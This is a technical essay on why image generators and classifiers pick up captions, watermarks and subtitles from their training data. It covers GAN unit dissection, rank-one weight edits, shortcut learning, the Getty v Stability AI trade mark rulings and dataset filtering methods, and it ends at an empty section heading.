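The claim that the network links lettering to cats is harder to assess because it needs a comparison with other subjects. One measure of such a link is the share of cat pictures with lettering divided by the share of all pictures with lettering. In a collection of nothing but cats, the two shares are the same, so the ratio is 1 whether captions appear on 1% of the pictures or 90%. A network trained on such a collection can't learn whether captions belong to cats in particular or to pictures in general. LSUN Cat does contain some mislabelled pictures, such as toys and collages, but they are too few and too varied to provide a good comparison.

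NVIDIA's bedroom and car generators don't provide the comparison either, because each is a separate network with its own weights. If the cat network drew more captions than the bedroom network, that would probably mean only that people caption more pictures of cats.

StyleGAN's cat network could have linked lettering to particular kinds of cat. Memes reuse popular photographs, so captions may be more common on photos of Grumpy Cat than on photos of a cat asleep in a basket, and a generator that matches its training pictures should learn that pattern. Someone could check this by comparing how often lettering appears on Grumpy Cat lookalikes and on the other cats in the 100,000 published StyleGAN images.

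### From dogs to cats

Suppose that a developer trains one StyleGAN network on 500,000 cat pictures, all with captions, and 500,000 dog pictures, all without. Captions now appear on every cat but only half of all pictures, so the ratio is 2 and the network has a real link to learn. The developer then picks a generated dog and a generated cat and gradually blends the 512 style numbers behind them:

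w_t = (1 − t) × w_dog + t × w_cat

At t = 0 the network draws the dog, at t = 1 it draws the cat, and in between it draws a picture for each mixture. An ideal generator would produce only dogs without captions and cats with captions, so the lettering would appear at the same step as the cat. A real generator usually produces intermediate pictures. White smears might appear above an animal that still has a dog's muzzle, or the cat might be complete before any letters appear. In either case, the network would have drawn a combination that was absent from its training images, which would show that it can change the animal and the lettering separately.

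If the lettering and the cat always changed together during blending, the network might use the same internal numbers for both, or separate numbers that rise together because they always did in training. Blending changes all the style numbers at once, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

The developer should also try a collection in which 30% of the cats and 30% of the dogs have captions. Averaged over many blends from dog to cat, the share of pictures with lettering should stay near 30%. If 30% of the cats and 5% of the dogs have captions, the share should rise from about 5% to about 30% as dogs turn into cats. Generators can learn such links, as Ditria and Drummond found when they marked only the portraits with glasses.

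### Finding and switching off units

Researchers can test whether a network can separate two features by changing one part of it and leaving the rest alone. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) developed a method for doing this with Progressive GAN. Each layer of the generator produces a stack of small grids of numbers, which they call units, and the layer they studied most closely has 512 of them. Each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the finished picture.

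1. They generate a set of pictures and use a separate network to label the pixels that show a tree, a sofa or any of several hundred other things.
2. They enlarge a unit's grid to the size of the picture and keep the points above a threshold. They then divide the area where these points overlap with, say, the trees by the total area that either covers. A perfect match scores 1.
3. They set a group of matching units to zero and generate the pictures again from the same random numbers. They also try forcing the units to a high value. The difference in the number of tree pixels measures how strongly the units cause trees to appear.

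Switching units off is a necessary step because a unit can be active wherever there are trees without helping to draw them. In the church generator, switching off the tree units removed trees but left the buildings in place. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and shape.

The labelling network can recognize only the things on its list, which doesn't include captions. Bau and colleagues found a unit in their living-room generator that consistently became active on white bars across the top and bottom of the picture, but the method couldn't name it because such bars weren't on the list either. The bars are very likely incidental content, and they appear roughly where a meme caption would. A generator can therefore have a unit that responds mainly to something nobody wanted it to learn.

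How hard an object is to remove also depends on the scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as the conference-room chairs. Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reflects how optional the network has learned the object to be in that scene, since a conference room may or may not have a window but a bedroom almost always does.

This is probably the closest thing to a measurable version of Shane's joke. If the suggestion is right, lettering should be easy to remove from StyleGAN's cats, most of which presumably have none, and hard to remove from the cats in the thought experiment, which all have it. But the suggestion is based on a handful of scene types. A better test would be to train several bedroom generators on collections in which different shares of the images show windows, then compare how easily the windows can be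 removed.

Forcing units on can also test which objects a network associates with which settings. When Bau and colleagues forced the door units on at a point on a building, the generator often drew a door in a suitable style and size, but it drew nothing when the point was in the sky. *On the Units of GANs* traced the same small change through the later layers. The change peaked at the twelfth layer, and its effect on the final layer was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. A similar test on a cat generator would force lettering units on at many points and check whether letters appear more readily in some settings than in others.

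### Watermarks in a church generator

The most relevant evidence comes from a network that generates pictures of churches. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a StyleGAN2 network that its developers had trained on LSUN's 126,000 church pictures. Some of the generated churches had translucent text across the middle or along the bottom, resembling stock-photo watermarks. In a sample of 1,000 images, the researchers counted 64 with visible text in the middle and 26 with visible text at the bottom. Some images may have had both, so at most 9% had text in either place.

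These counts are a poor guide to how many training pictures had watermarks, because the researchers generated the images with truncation at ψ = 0.5, which probably made watermarks rarer. In the model of truncation used earlier for captions, a feature on 6.4% of pictures at this setting would appear on about 22% without truncation. That model is crude, so the true figure could be quite different.

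The researchers first tried switching off units. They outlined the text in ten generated images and ranked the units by their activity in the outlined areas, relative to their usual variation. Switching off the top 30 removed the text in the middle but left some at the bottom. Switching off 60 still left some text and began to alter the churches. They then tried a rank-one update, a small change to the weights of one layer.

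| Change to the network | Images with text in the middle, out of 1,000 | Images with text at the bottom, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units switched off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units switched off | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

The update treats a layer as a kind of lookup table. At each position in the picture, the layer receives a list of numbers, k, which Bau and colleagues call a key. It multiplies the key by its weights, W, to get a value, v = Wk, which determines a small patch of the next layer's grids. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys, so changing the value for one key should change what the network draws in all of them.

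The difficulty is to change one value without disturbing the others. For a simple layer, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a key k* for the places to change, and the new value v* that the layer should produce there.
2. Collect the keys from many generated pictures and calculate a matrix C, which records how their numbers vary together.
3. Calculate d = C⁻¹k*. This list of numbers picks out what is distinctive about k*, giving less weight to patterns that are common among all the keys.
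4. Replace the old weights W₀ with W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ. Here Λ is another list of numbers, chosen so that W₁k* = v*.

The formula comes from minimizing the total squared error in all the stored values while requiring the new one to be exact. "Rank one" means the entire change to the weights is the product of two lists, Λ and d. In the paper's example, a layer has about 1.2 million weights, but once d is fixed, only 2,304 numbers are left to choose.

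The formula also shows why the change can be selective. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by Λ × (d·k), where d·k is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. If d·k is close to zero, as it should be for most bricks and sky, that part of the picture hardly changes. A real layer also has steps that aren't simple multiplication, so Bau and colleagues use an optimization program to find Λ instead of solving for it directly.

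For the watermarks, the researchers derived d from the ten outlined images. As the target, they used one image whose text had been removed by switching off 30 units. They expected the update to loosely approximate that earlier change, but it removed the text more completely and changed little else in the picture. No text appeared in 1,000 images, so the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, though it may not be zero.

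### What removing the text can prove

Even without the edit, more than 90% of the sampled churches had no visible watermark, so the network could draw churches without one. With the edit, the network draws nearly the same church from the same random numbers but leaves out the text, so the church in a watermarked picture doesn't depend on the watermark.

Being able to remove the text doesn't show that the network treats it as foreign to the picture. People chose which areas to outline, and the method works on wanted content too. Bau and colleagues used it to remove earrings from faces and to replace the main windows of churches with blank wall, even though windows are part of a church.

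Failing to remove something is also weak evidence about how the network represents it. After switching off 60 units, a researcher might reasonably have concluded that the network couldn't fully separate text from churches. The rank-one update showed that the problem was working with whole units. A feature may depend on a particular combination of many units, each of which also helps to draw other things. A better method might also remove the chairs from conference rooms.

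The same kind of edit would probably work on StyleGAN's cats, but the church result doesn't guarantee it. The church text appeared in two regular places, while meme captions vary in position and length and may be tied to particular photographs. The church result does show that lettering in generated pictures isn't limited to cats.

### Classifiers that rely on marks

Some image classifiers fit Shane's description much better than StyleGAN does, because they use a printed mark to decide what a picture shows. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this a shortcut, a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other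 two corners. The network learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. People would expect it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended clue.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that treated text as evidence of a horse. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, had a line of text naming their source. The classifier was based on Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep learning. When the researchers divided its "horse" score among the pixels of a picture, much of the score came from the corner with the text.

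The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. Cutting out the source tag greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score, and adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A deep network trained for the same task was almost unaffected by the tag, but it used a different shortcut. It recognized some aeroplanes partly by the plain blue borders that the researchers' software had added to make the pictures square.

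Watermarks affect modern networks too. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet's training set have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has one. When the team added a translucent Chinese watermark to every validation picture, the accuracy of a range of classifiers fell by 10.7 percentage points on average. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

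The new watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", which is unrelated to cartons, so the classifiers were responding to the presence of a watermark more than to its wording. Even the versions of CLIP in the study, which learn to match web images with their descriptions, lost 3.6 to 4.9 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, the web collection used to train some of these versions, which may explain why training on billions of pictures didn't remove the problem.

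Pictures misclassified as cartons account for only part of the lost accuracy. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, much less than the drop in accuracy. The watermark probably hid part of some objects, and other categories also respond to it. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of characters to 998 pictures and compared the outputs of 20 ImageNet networks with and without them. Chinese characters raised the scores for categories such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 categories were sensitive to them. Latin letters mainly affected categories such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a sensible clue.

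Training without category labels doesn't prevent shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn without labels to summarize images for use by other programs. One of them, PubMedCLIP, rated pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both images had text printed on them. A classifier built on its summaries reached 88.6% accuracy overall, averaged over the two classes. But on the part of the data from many sources, it wrongly flagged 40% of the X-rays from patients without COVID-19.

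The same researchers found that CLIP compared two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, whereas two other networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, used the truck itself. When they added the logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, the accuracy of a classifier based on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. CLIP is trained to match pictures with descriptions, and printed text often helps a great deal with that. The comparison can't fully separate the two causes, because CLIP also learned from a different collection of pictures.

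### Why a caption is not a shortcut

A classifier and a generator can both fit their training pictures well and still produce something people don't want, but only the classifier has got a label wrong. Suppose 80 of the 400 horse pictures in a collection have a source tag, and only 8 of the other pictures do. A rule that labels every tagged picture a horse is right for 80 of the 88, or 91%. The rule is useful within that collection, but it is wrong about a tagged picture of a Ferrari, because whether a picture shows a horse doesn't depend on how somebody collected the training data.

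An unconditional generator is trained to match its training collection, not to identify what a picture shows. It is therefore working correctly if captions appear in its output as often as they do in that collection. The developer may well dislike the captions, but that is because the collection differs from the pictures the developer wanted.

A generator also has to learn more than a classifier does. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a classifier can rely on any feature that separates the categories in its data, without learning how that feature fits together with the rest of the object. In their example, standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. A generator that learned only texture would produce sheets of fur with no animal, which the discriminator would easily classify as fake. So a classifier can learn to identify cat pictures by their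 captions alone, but a generator trained on the same pictures has to learn both the caption and the cat.

The discriminator in a GAN is a classifier that labels images "real" or "generated". It can use captions as a clue only until the generator draws them as often as they appear in the training set. The horse classifier was trained without a generator that could add source tags to pictures of cars, so the tag remained a useful clue throughout.

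## Watermarks and subtitles in text-to-image and video models

Unlike StyleGAN's cat network, a text-to-image model trains on captioned pictures of almost everything, so it can learn which captions tend to come with lettering. It draws the lettering when a prompt resembles those captions, even if the user doesn't want it.

The best-documented examples are Getty Images watermarks in pictures from Stable Diffusion. Getty, a stock-photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind most versions of the model. The High Court of Justice's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), describes in detail both sides' tests, Stability's internal messages and users' complaints.

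### How a watermark becomes tied to a prompt

Pictures on Getty's main website have a translucent grey banner with the agency's name on it and the photographer's name underneath. Each picture's web page also contains the caption as alt text, a hidden description of the picture. LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, lists 5.85 billion web addresses of pictures with their alt text. One Getty caption in the High Court of Justice's judgment names Barack Obama, François Hollande, the South Lawn of the White House and the date, but doesn't mention the banner.

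Suppose such a banner appears on 1% of the pictures in a training collection, but on 50% of those with captions typical of news photos. An unconditional model that matched this collection would put the banner on 1% of its pictures, while a text-to-image model that matched it would put the banner on half of the news photos users request and almost none of the watercolours.

The descriptions don't indicate which news photos have a banner, so the model can only treat the banner as something that appears by chance, like clouds in the sky. A word in the prompt could reliably remove the banner only if the descriptions had used that word consistently. Developers can add such a label during training, but alt text seldom contains one.

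The technical experts for the two sides agreed on most of this. They told the court that the likelihood of a watermark depends at least on the prompt and on how often the mark appears in the training data. They also thought it may be harder to find a prompt that produces a watermark than one that reproduces a memorised picture. A memorised picture's own description is an obvious prompt to try, whereas a watermark came with many different descriptions.

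User reports fit this account. In September 2022, someone warned Stability's founder in a message that prompts with the phrase "vector art", meaning digital illustrations built from lines and shapes, very often produced a repeated watermark from iStock, Getty's sister site. Another user found the iStock mark on well over half of the pictures from one prompt. Someone else wanted a drawing of the northern lights and kept getting night photographs with Getty's banner. When another user added "trending on ArtStation", a reference to a website for digital artists, to a vector-art prompt, only one picture had the iStock logo.

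People mostly report prompts that went wrong, so these examples can't show how often the mark appears overall. But they suggest that it depends on the subject and style. A user could avoid it by asking for a different subject or style, but that wouldn't help much if they want vector art.

### Why negative prompts only partly work

Many image programs let the user enter a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture. This uses a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the diffusion network estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty description. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

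ε = ε_empty + s × (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

Here ε is the noise estimate the program uses, and s is the guidance strength, normally above 1. A negative prompt replaces the empty description, so the program steers the image away from whatever the network associates with the unwanted words.

A simplified calculation shows why the result varies so much. Let the odds of a watermark be the chance that a picture has one divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the watermark is independent of everything else in the picture, ideal guidance would give:

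odds in the output = (odds for the prompt)^s / (odds for the second description)^(s − 1)

The table uses s = 2 and a prompt for which half of the matching training pictures have the mark. All the shares are invented.

| Second description | Share of its training pictures with the mark | Share of generated pictures with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1% | 99% |
| "Watermark", weakly linked to the mark | 20% | 80% |
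| "Watermark", moderately linked | 50% | 50% |
| "Watermark", strongly linked | 90% | 10% |

In this model, ordinary guidance makes the mark more likely to appear, because the mark is more common with this prompt than in general and guidance exaggerates the difference. A negative prompt helps a lot only if the network has learned a strong link between the word and the mark, which is hard to learn from descriptions that leave the mark out. Real programs only approximate the formula, so the percentages are only illustrative.

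The High Court of Justice's judgment includes mixed reports from users about whether negative prompts remove watermarks. One wrote on Reddit that a negative prompt of "watermark" or "text" usually worked. Another still got many watermarks with "watermark" as a negative prompt. A third asked version 2.1 for a Japanese temple garden and got something like Getty's grey stamp on half of the pictures. A faint version remained after the negative prompt "text", which may have affected the letters more than the banner behind them. That prompt could also remove wanted lettering, such as the name on a shop sign.

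### Signatures, subtitles and platform logos

Other unwanted marks tend to appear in the kinds of pictures and videos that had them in training. In December 2022, people complained about Lensa, a Prisma Labs app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into painted portraits. Some of the portraits had a scrawl in the corner that looked like an artist's signature. Painters often sign their work, so a model can learn that a painting has a small squiggle near the bottom. The names differ between painters, which would explain why the scrawl was illegible. An illegible scrawl can't identify an artist whose work the model trained on.

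In ModelScope's text-to-video model, which researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba released in March 2023, the mark depended less on the subject. The model's clips often had Shutterstock's watermark across them. Its training data included WebVid, a collection of about 10 million short clips from Shutterstock's website, where the preview versions have the watermark, so much of what the model learned about motion came from watermarked clips. The mark is more like the compression damage in LSUN's bedrooms than the meme captions on cats, because avoiding one subject or style would not avoid it.

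MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that Google's video model Veo 3 added garbled subtitles to clips with dialogue, even when users asked for none. Google had announced improvements in June, but users were still complaining a month later. Many web videos have subtitles in the picture itself, so a model trained on them would learn to put text under people who are talking. Google hasn't published Veo 3's training data, though, so this explanation is an inference from the output.

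OpenAI hasn't published the training data for its video model Sora. In 2025 the Washington Post tested Sora and got clips with the logos of video platforms. These logos suggest what kind of video was in the training data, but they can't show which files OpenAI used or how it obtained them. They are separate from the watermark that OpenAI's software adds to Sora's clips to label them as AI-generated.

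### What different versions of Stable Diffusion produced

The evidence for Stable Diffusion is much fuller, because the court had to consider each version separately. Getty said its marks had appeared on pictures from several versions, which had different training data and filters. For each version, Getty had to show that at least one user in the United Kingdom had probably received a picture with one of its marks.

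The table summarizes the High Court of Justice's conclusions. "Yes" means the judge, Joanna Smith, thought it more likely than not that this had happened in ordinary use.

| Version | Release | Getty Images mark | iStock mark | Trade mark infringement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | August 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for iStock marks |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | November and December 2022 | Yes | No evidence | Yes, for Getty Images marks |
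| XL | 2023 | No evidence | No evidence | No |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | No evidence | No evidence | No |

The marks were often distorted. The "m" in the Getty banner had an extra arch in one version 2.1 picture of a musician, and the banner in a picture of the temple gardens had an extra character between the "a" and the "g". In both, the photographer's name beneath the agency's name was an unreadable smudge. This is consistent with repetition making lettering more accurate, since every Getty banner has the same agency name but the photographer's name varies. The photographer's name is probably also in smaller type, so repetition may not be the only reason.

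From version 1.2 onwards, the developers tried to remove watermarked pictures from the training data by excluding any that another program rated as more than 50% likely to have a watermark. Watermarks continued to appear. Stability's expert, Professor Brox, told the court that he didn't know whether the threshold was cautious or how many watermarked pictures remained.

In an internal message on 4 February 2023, during the development of later versions, a developer wrote that watermarks were "in half of the data", so he expected clearly visible ones in the output. On 10 March, a colleague said that an early version of XL was drawing a watermark in every other picture. A model that matched its training distribution would produce watermarks at the same rate as they appear in the data. The agreement here may be a coincidence, since the messages are informal and may refer to different training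 runs.

The same colleague had seen no watermarks from a newer test version. Others were still seeing them in XL's pictures, along with unrequested pieces of furniture. One of them suspected that the "watermark killer" was causing the furniture. The judge took this to be a filter or other function for preventing watermarks. She concluded from the messages, and from the lack of complaints after the release, that Stability had largely solved the problem before XL reached the public.

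### How often the marks appeared

Getty's lawyers tested seven versions of Stable Diffusion, with help from Getty's expert, Professor Farid. They used captions from Getty's website, captions reworded by ChatGPT, and short prompts of their own such as "Obama, news photo" and "Vector art spaceship". All three kinds of prompt produced marks in versions 1.2 to 1.4. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, the tests produced only the Getty Images mark. In XL and 1.6, 2,600 attempts produced no marks.

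The later versions could still draw the Getty banner, but very rarely. Separate tests for Getty's copyright claim produced four pictures with it. One, from XL, showed the actor Donald Glover. The other three, from 1.6, showed a stadium in Brisbane, though one of their prompts contained the words "Getty Images stock photo".

The High Court of Justice gave little weight to the tests that used captions, because there was no sign that ordinary users copied captions into Stable Diffusion. In 10,000 real prompts for XL and 1.6, only one matched five or more words of a Getty caption, the unremarkable "a flower in the middle of the desert". Among users of Getty's own image generator, the rate was about 15 in 10,000. The judge accepted the "news photo" and "vector art" prompts as realistic because real users had typed both.

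Stability intended its main test to be more representative. It drew 1,000 prompts at random from a public database of Stable Diffusion prompts and generated 4,000 pictures with each of versions 1.4, 2.1, XL and 1.6. None of the pictures had a Getty or iStock watermark. Both experts thought the prompts might lean towards artistic subjects, in which case the test would underestimate how often watermarks appear. They also agreed that Getty's tests probably overestimated it.

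The result for version 1.4 shows that the test could rule out little, because Stability accepted that this version had produced marks in ordinary use. If one picture in 10,000 had a mark, a sample of 4,000 independent pictures would contain none about 67% of the time (0.9999^4000). According to Stability's founder, users of its DreamStudio website had made 170 million pictures by October 2022. At the same rate, 17,000 of those pictures would have had a mark.

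Getty's failed attempts with XL and 1.6 are better evidence of an improvement, since the same kinds of prompt had worked on the earlier versions, but nobody measured how often watermarks appeared in ordinary use. Stability held more than 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had generated, and a sample of those would have given a good estimate. Its lawyers said transferring the collection would take 472 hours and storing it would be extremely expensive, and Getty decided not to ask for it.

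### The court's decision on trade marks

Trade mark law protects signs that tell customers where goods or services come from. Getty relied on three rules in the Trade Marks Act 1994:

- The first covers an identical sign on identical goods or services, with no need to prove confusion.
- The second covers a similar sign that is likely to confuse the public.
- The third protects well-known marks from damage to their reputation or from others taking unfair advantage of them.

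The High Court of Justice found infringement under the first rule only for iStock marks from version 1. It found infringement under the second rule for iStock marks from version 1 and Getty Images marks from version 2. It dismissed the claim under the third rule.

These findings depended on particular pictures. The temple-garden banner with the extra character was not identical to Getty's mark, but the judge found it similar enough to confuse people. She said a smudge or a heavily distorted word probably wouldn't infringe. A model that garbles a watermark is therefore less likely to infringe than one that copies it accurately.

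Stability argued that users were responsible for the pictures they made and would understand that a watermark was a side effect of training. The judge accepted that many technically experienced users knew why the marks appeared. But she thought some of them could still believe that Getty had licensed its photographs to Stability, and less experienced users might think that the picture came from Getty. She also saw no reason why a user who hadn't asked for a watermark should feel responsible for it.

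The academic group that helped to develop version 1 had also published it on its own pages, and the judge found that Stability wasn't liable for releasing those copies. She described her trade mark findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope", and said it was impossible to know how many similar marks users had generated.

### Copyright, the appeal and the American case

The court did not decide whether training on Getty's photographs infringes copyright. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about pictures that allegedly copied its photographs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

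The remaining copyright claim was about the model itself. British law restricts importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy" of a protected work. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because making its weights in the United Kingdom would have involved unlawful copying, even if the finished weights contained no photographs. The High Court agreed that something intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, can be an article, but held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not an infringing copy.

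The same judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, on 16 December 2025 according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that the judge saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software more generally. An undated case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

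Getty has also filed a complaint against Stability's parent company in the United States, according to the High Court of Justice's judgment. The English ruling doesn't decide whether the training was lawful there.

### What a generated watermark shows about the training data

A recognizable Getty banner on a generated picture is very strong evidence that the model trained on pictures with that banner. The experts on both sides of the case agreed, and it's hard to think of another way a network could produce a particular company's name in a grey box. But this is evidence about a model only if the picture came from that model. The court had 26 pictures, generated by members of the public, with Getty Images marks, but it knew the exact version for only a handful. Some may have come from versions or services outside the case. Stable Diffusion also accepts an existing picture as a starting point,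 so a user could accidentally supply the watermark.

The watermark alone doesn't show where the developers found the marked pictures. One of Stability's employees suggested in an internal message that some had reached the training data through Pinterest, where people had posted copies. Stability did admit in this case that at least some training pictures came from Getty's own websites.

A watermark in a generated image doesn't show how many watermarked pictures were in the training data. In Getty Images' High Court case against Stability AI, the experts pointed to an earlier study in which models memorised whole pictures that appeared between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data. They offered this range as a rough guide but didn't know whether it applies to watermarks. The court declined to estimate how many Getty pictures Stability had used.

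The absence of watermarks in a model's output is weak evidence about what it trained on. For the purposes of the trial, Stability did not dispute that 17 Getty works had been used to train versions 1.4, 2.0 and XL. Yet XL almost never drew the watermark, even when people tried to produce it. Filtering out watermarked copies can hide the source of a collection while leaving unmarked copies of the same photographs in it.

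A Getty banner on a new scene suggests that the model has learned a pattern shared by many photographs. It does not show that the picture beneath copies a particular photograph. The experts thought that a model probably has to be trained on many different pictures with the mark, with many different descriptions, before it can draw the mark separately. If the mark appeared on only one training picture, repeated many times, they would expect the model to memorise the whole picture. They also called learning the shared pattern memorisation, using the word more broadly than for a copy of one image.

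To show that a generated picture copies a particular photograph, a researcher would need several further pieces of evidence:

1. The photograph was in the data that the model actually trained on. Its presence in LAION's original list isn't enough, because the developers filtered the list first. For a model with secret training data, researchers have to infer this from the model's behaviour, which Webster calls a challenging problem in its own right.
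2. The two pictures match closely in the parts outside the watermark. Webster covered the areas that varied before comparing images. Here the researcher would have to cover the banner, since two unrelated photographs look more alike if both have one. Webster's test also missed some obvious copies because of a slightly different crop.
3. The match is closer than chance would explain. Many photographs of the same stadium look alike, so the researcher should also compare the generated picture with similar photographs that the model never saw.
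4. The same details return when the model starts from different random noise.

The strongest test would be to retrain the model without the photograph, but this is rarely practical for a model of this size. The High Court of Justice had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's copyright works or that any generated picture derived from one.

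## Keeping unwanted content out and checking the result

Developers who want a generator to draw cats without meme text have to supply information that the training pictures lack. They can delete the affected pictures, crop them, label them, or simulate the added text during training. All of these methods have drawbacks, usually extra time, less variety or the loss of some wanted pictures.

### Choosing pictures by formula and by hand

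The NVIDIA team made CelebA-HQ, the face dataset used to train Progressive GAN to generate large portraits, from the 202,599 photographs in CelebA. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* describes how the team first ran every photograph through a network trained to remove JPEG damage and another that enlarged it fourfold. They then cropped each picture around the face, ranked the results by a quality score, and kept the best 30,000, about 15%.

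The score is higher for pictures that have a wide range of both broad shapes and fine detail, about equally strong in every direction. Blurred photographs lack fine detail, and printed photographs can have dot patterns that run in particular directions, so both get low scores.

A formula like this takes little computation, but it detects only flaws that lower a picture's score. A small, sharp watermark adds fine detail, so it might hardly lower the score. The team chose 30,000 pictures as a compromise between quality and variation because that number seemed to give the best results.

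NVIDIA's researchers used automatic filters to clean FFHQ, the 70,000 Flickr portraits used to train StyleGAN to generate faces, then had Mechanical Turk workers remove the remaining statues, paintings and photos of photos. People can apply rules that are hard to turn into a formula, but they are slow. At the LSUN workers' pace of about a second and a half per picture, one person working without a break would need 29 hours to check 70,000 pictures and 95 years to check the two billion in LAION-2B.

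In an extreme case of selection, Janelle Shane of AI Weirdness used a video of a single cat, which kept out memes but also removed nearly all variety.

### How many web pictures contain text

The simplest rule, deleting every picture with text in it, would remove more than half of the LAION-2B web collection, including street scenes, book covers and bottles with labels. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on 1.99 billion of its pictures and found text in 54.6% of them.

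In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION pictures by hand. In about 40%, text in the picture matched words in its description, as when a book cover is described by its title. Another 9.8% had text unrelated to the description, such as the name of a website. This group probably contains much of the incidental content, because the description gives a text-to-image model no sign that the text is there.

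LAION's filter was meant to select accurate descriptions, but it also favoured pictures with the same words printed on them. LAION's builders used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its description, and dropped pairs that scored below 0.28. Lin and colleagues found that pictures with text scored 0.336 on average, and those without scored 0.322. Painting over the text lowered the average to 0.297, while painting over randomly placed areas lowered it only to 0.326.

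To correct this, Maini and colleagues covered the text in each picture, scored the picture again, and kept the half of the pictures that still best matched their descriptions. In their largest test, a recognition network trained on these pictures reached 25.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 20.4% without the filter. Deleting every picture whose text matched its description gave 23.1%.

This filter would be less useful for a generator because it keeps a photograph with a website's name across it as long as the photograph itself fits the description. The generator would then train on the original picture, with the text still in place.

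### Filters in recent models

Most developers now look for watermarks and overlaid text with a dedicated detector. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of 103.8 million pictures selected from 2.9 billion. Near the end of the process, a list of blocked websites, including Shutterstock and Getty, removed 2.42 million pictures. Two watermark detectors then removed another 3.36 million, about 3.1% of those that reached this stage.

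The 3.1% figure doesn't show how common watermarks are on the web, because earlier filters had removed small pictures, unattractive ones and duplicates. The order of the steps could also lose clean pictures. When a picture had several near-copies, Aubin and colleagues kept the one with the best resolution and attractiveness score. If that copy had a watermark, the next filter could delete it after they had already discarded a clean one.

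Other developers report much larger losses. According to ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the filter for the previous version excluded about 35% of the collection because the pictures had watermarks, overlaid text, subtitles or mosaic patterns, even minor ones. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because ByteDance filtered a different set of pictures and looked for more kinds of flaw than the MONET team's watermark detectors did.

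Removing every picture that contains text also makes it harder for a model to learn spelling. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) scored each picture by how much of its area contained confidently recognized text. It kept pictures with very low scores and those with very high ones, whose text is large and clear, and dropped some of those in between. Together with filters for other flaws, this reduced the dataset from 39.1 million pictures to 19.1 million.

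*HiDream-I1* (2025) used a ready-made watermark detector from LAION. To find compression damage, it also temporarily saved each picture as a JPEG and measured the file size per pixel. An unusually small file suggests that the picture has little detail left, often because someone had already compressed it heavily. The test could also reject a good photograph of a clear sky, which has little detail to begin with.

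Developers of video generators use text detectors to filter out clips with subtitles or channel logos. Subtitles in training videos may be the source of Veo 3's garbled subtitles. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) lists text detection among several filters with adjustable thresholds. *Goku* (2025) reports discarding clips of about 480 × 864 pixels if the largest piece of text covers more than 2% of the frame, with a limit of 1% for clips larger than 720 × 1280.

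At the smaller size, 2% is about 8,300 pixels, the area of a subtitle 415 pixels wide and 20 pixels high. The filter should therefore catch most full lines of subtitles, but it would miss a small logo. It would also miss several small logos together, because only the largest piece counts.

In *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), text recognition first removes the obvious cases, then a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, tags the remaining clips for watermarks and other flaws. The model also writes the training descriptions in the same pass, which saves computing time.

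### What a detector misses and what it wastes

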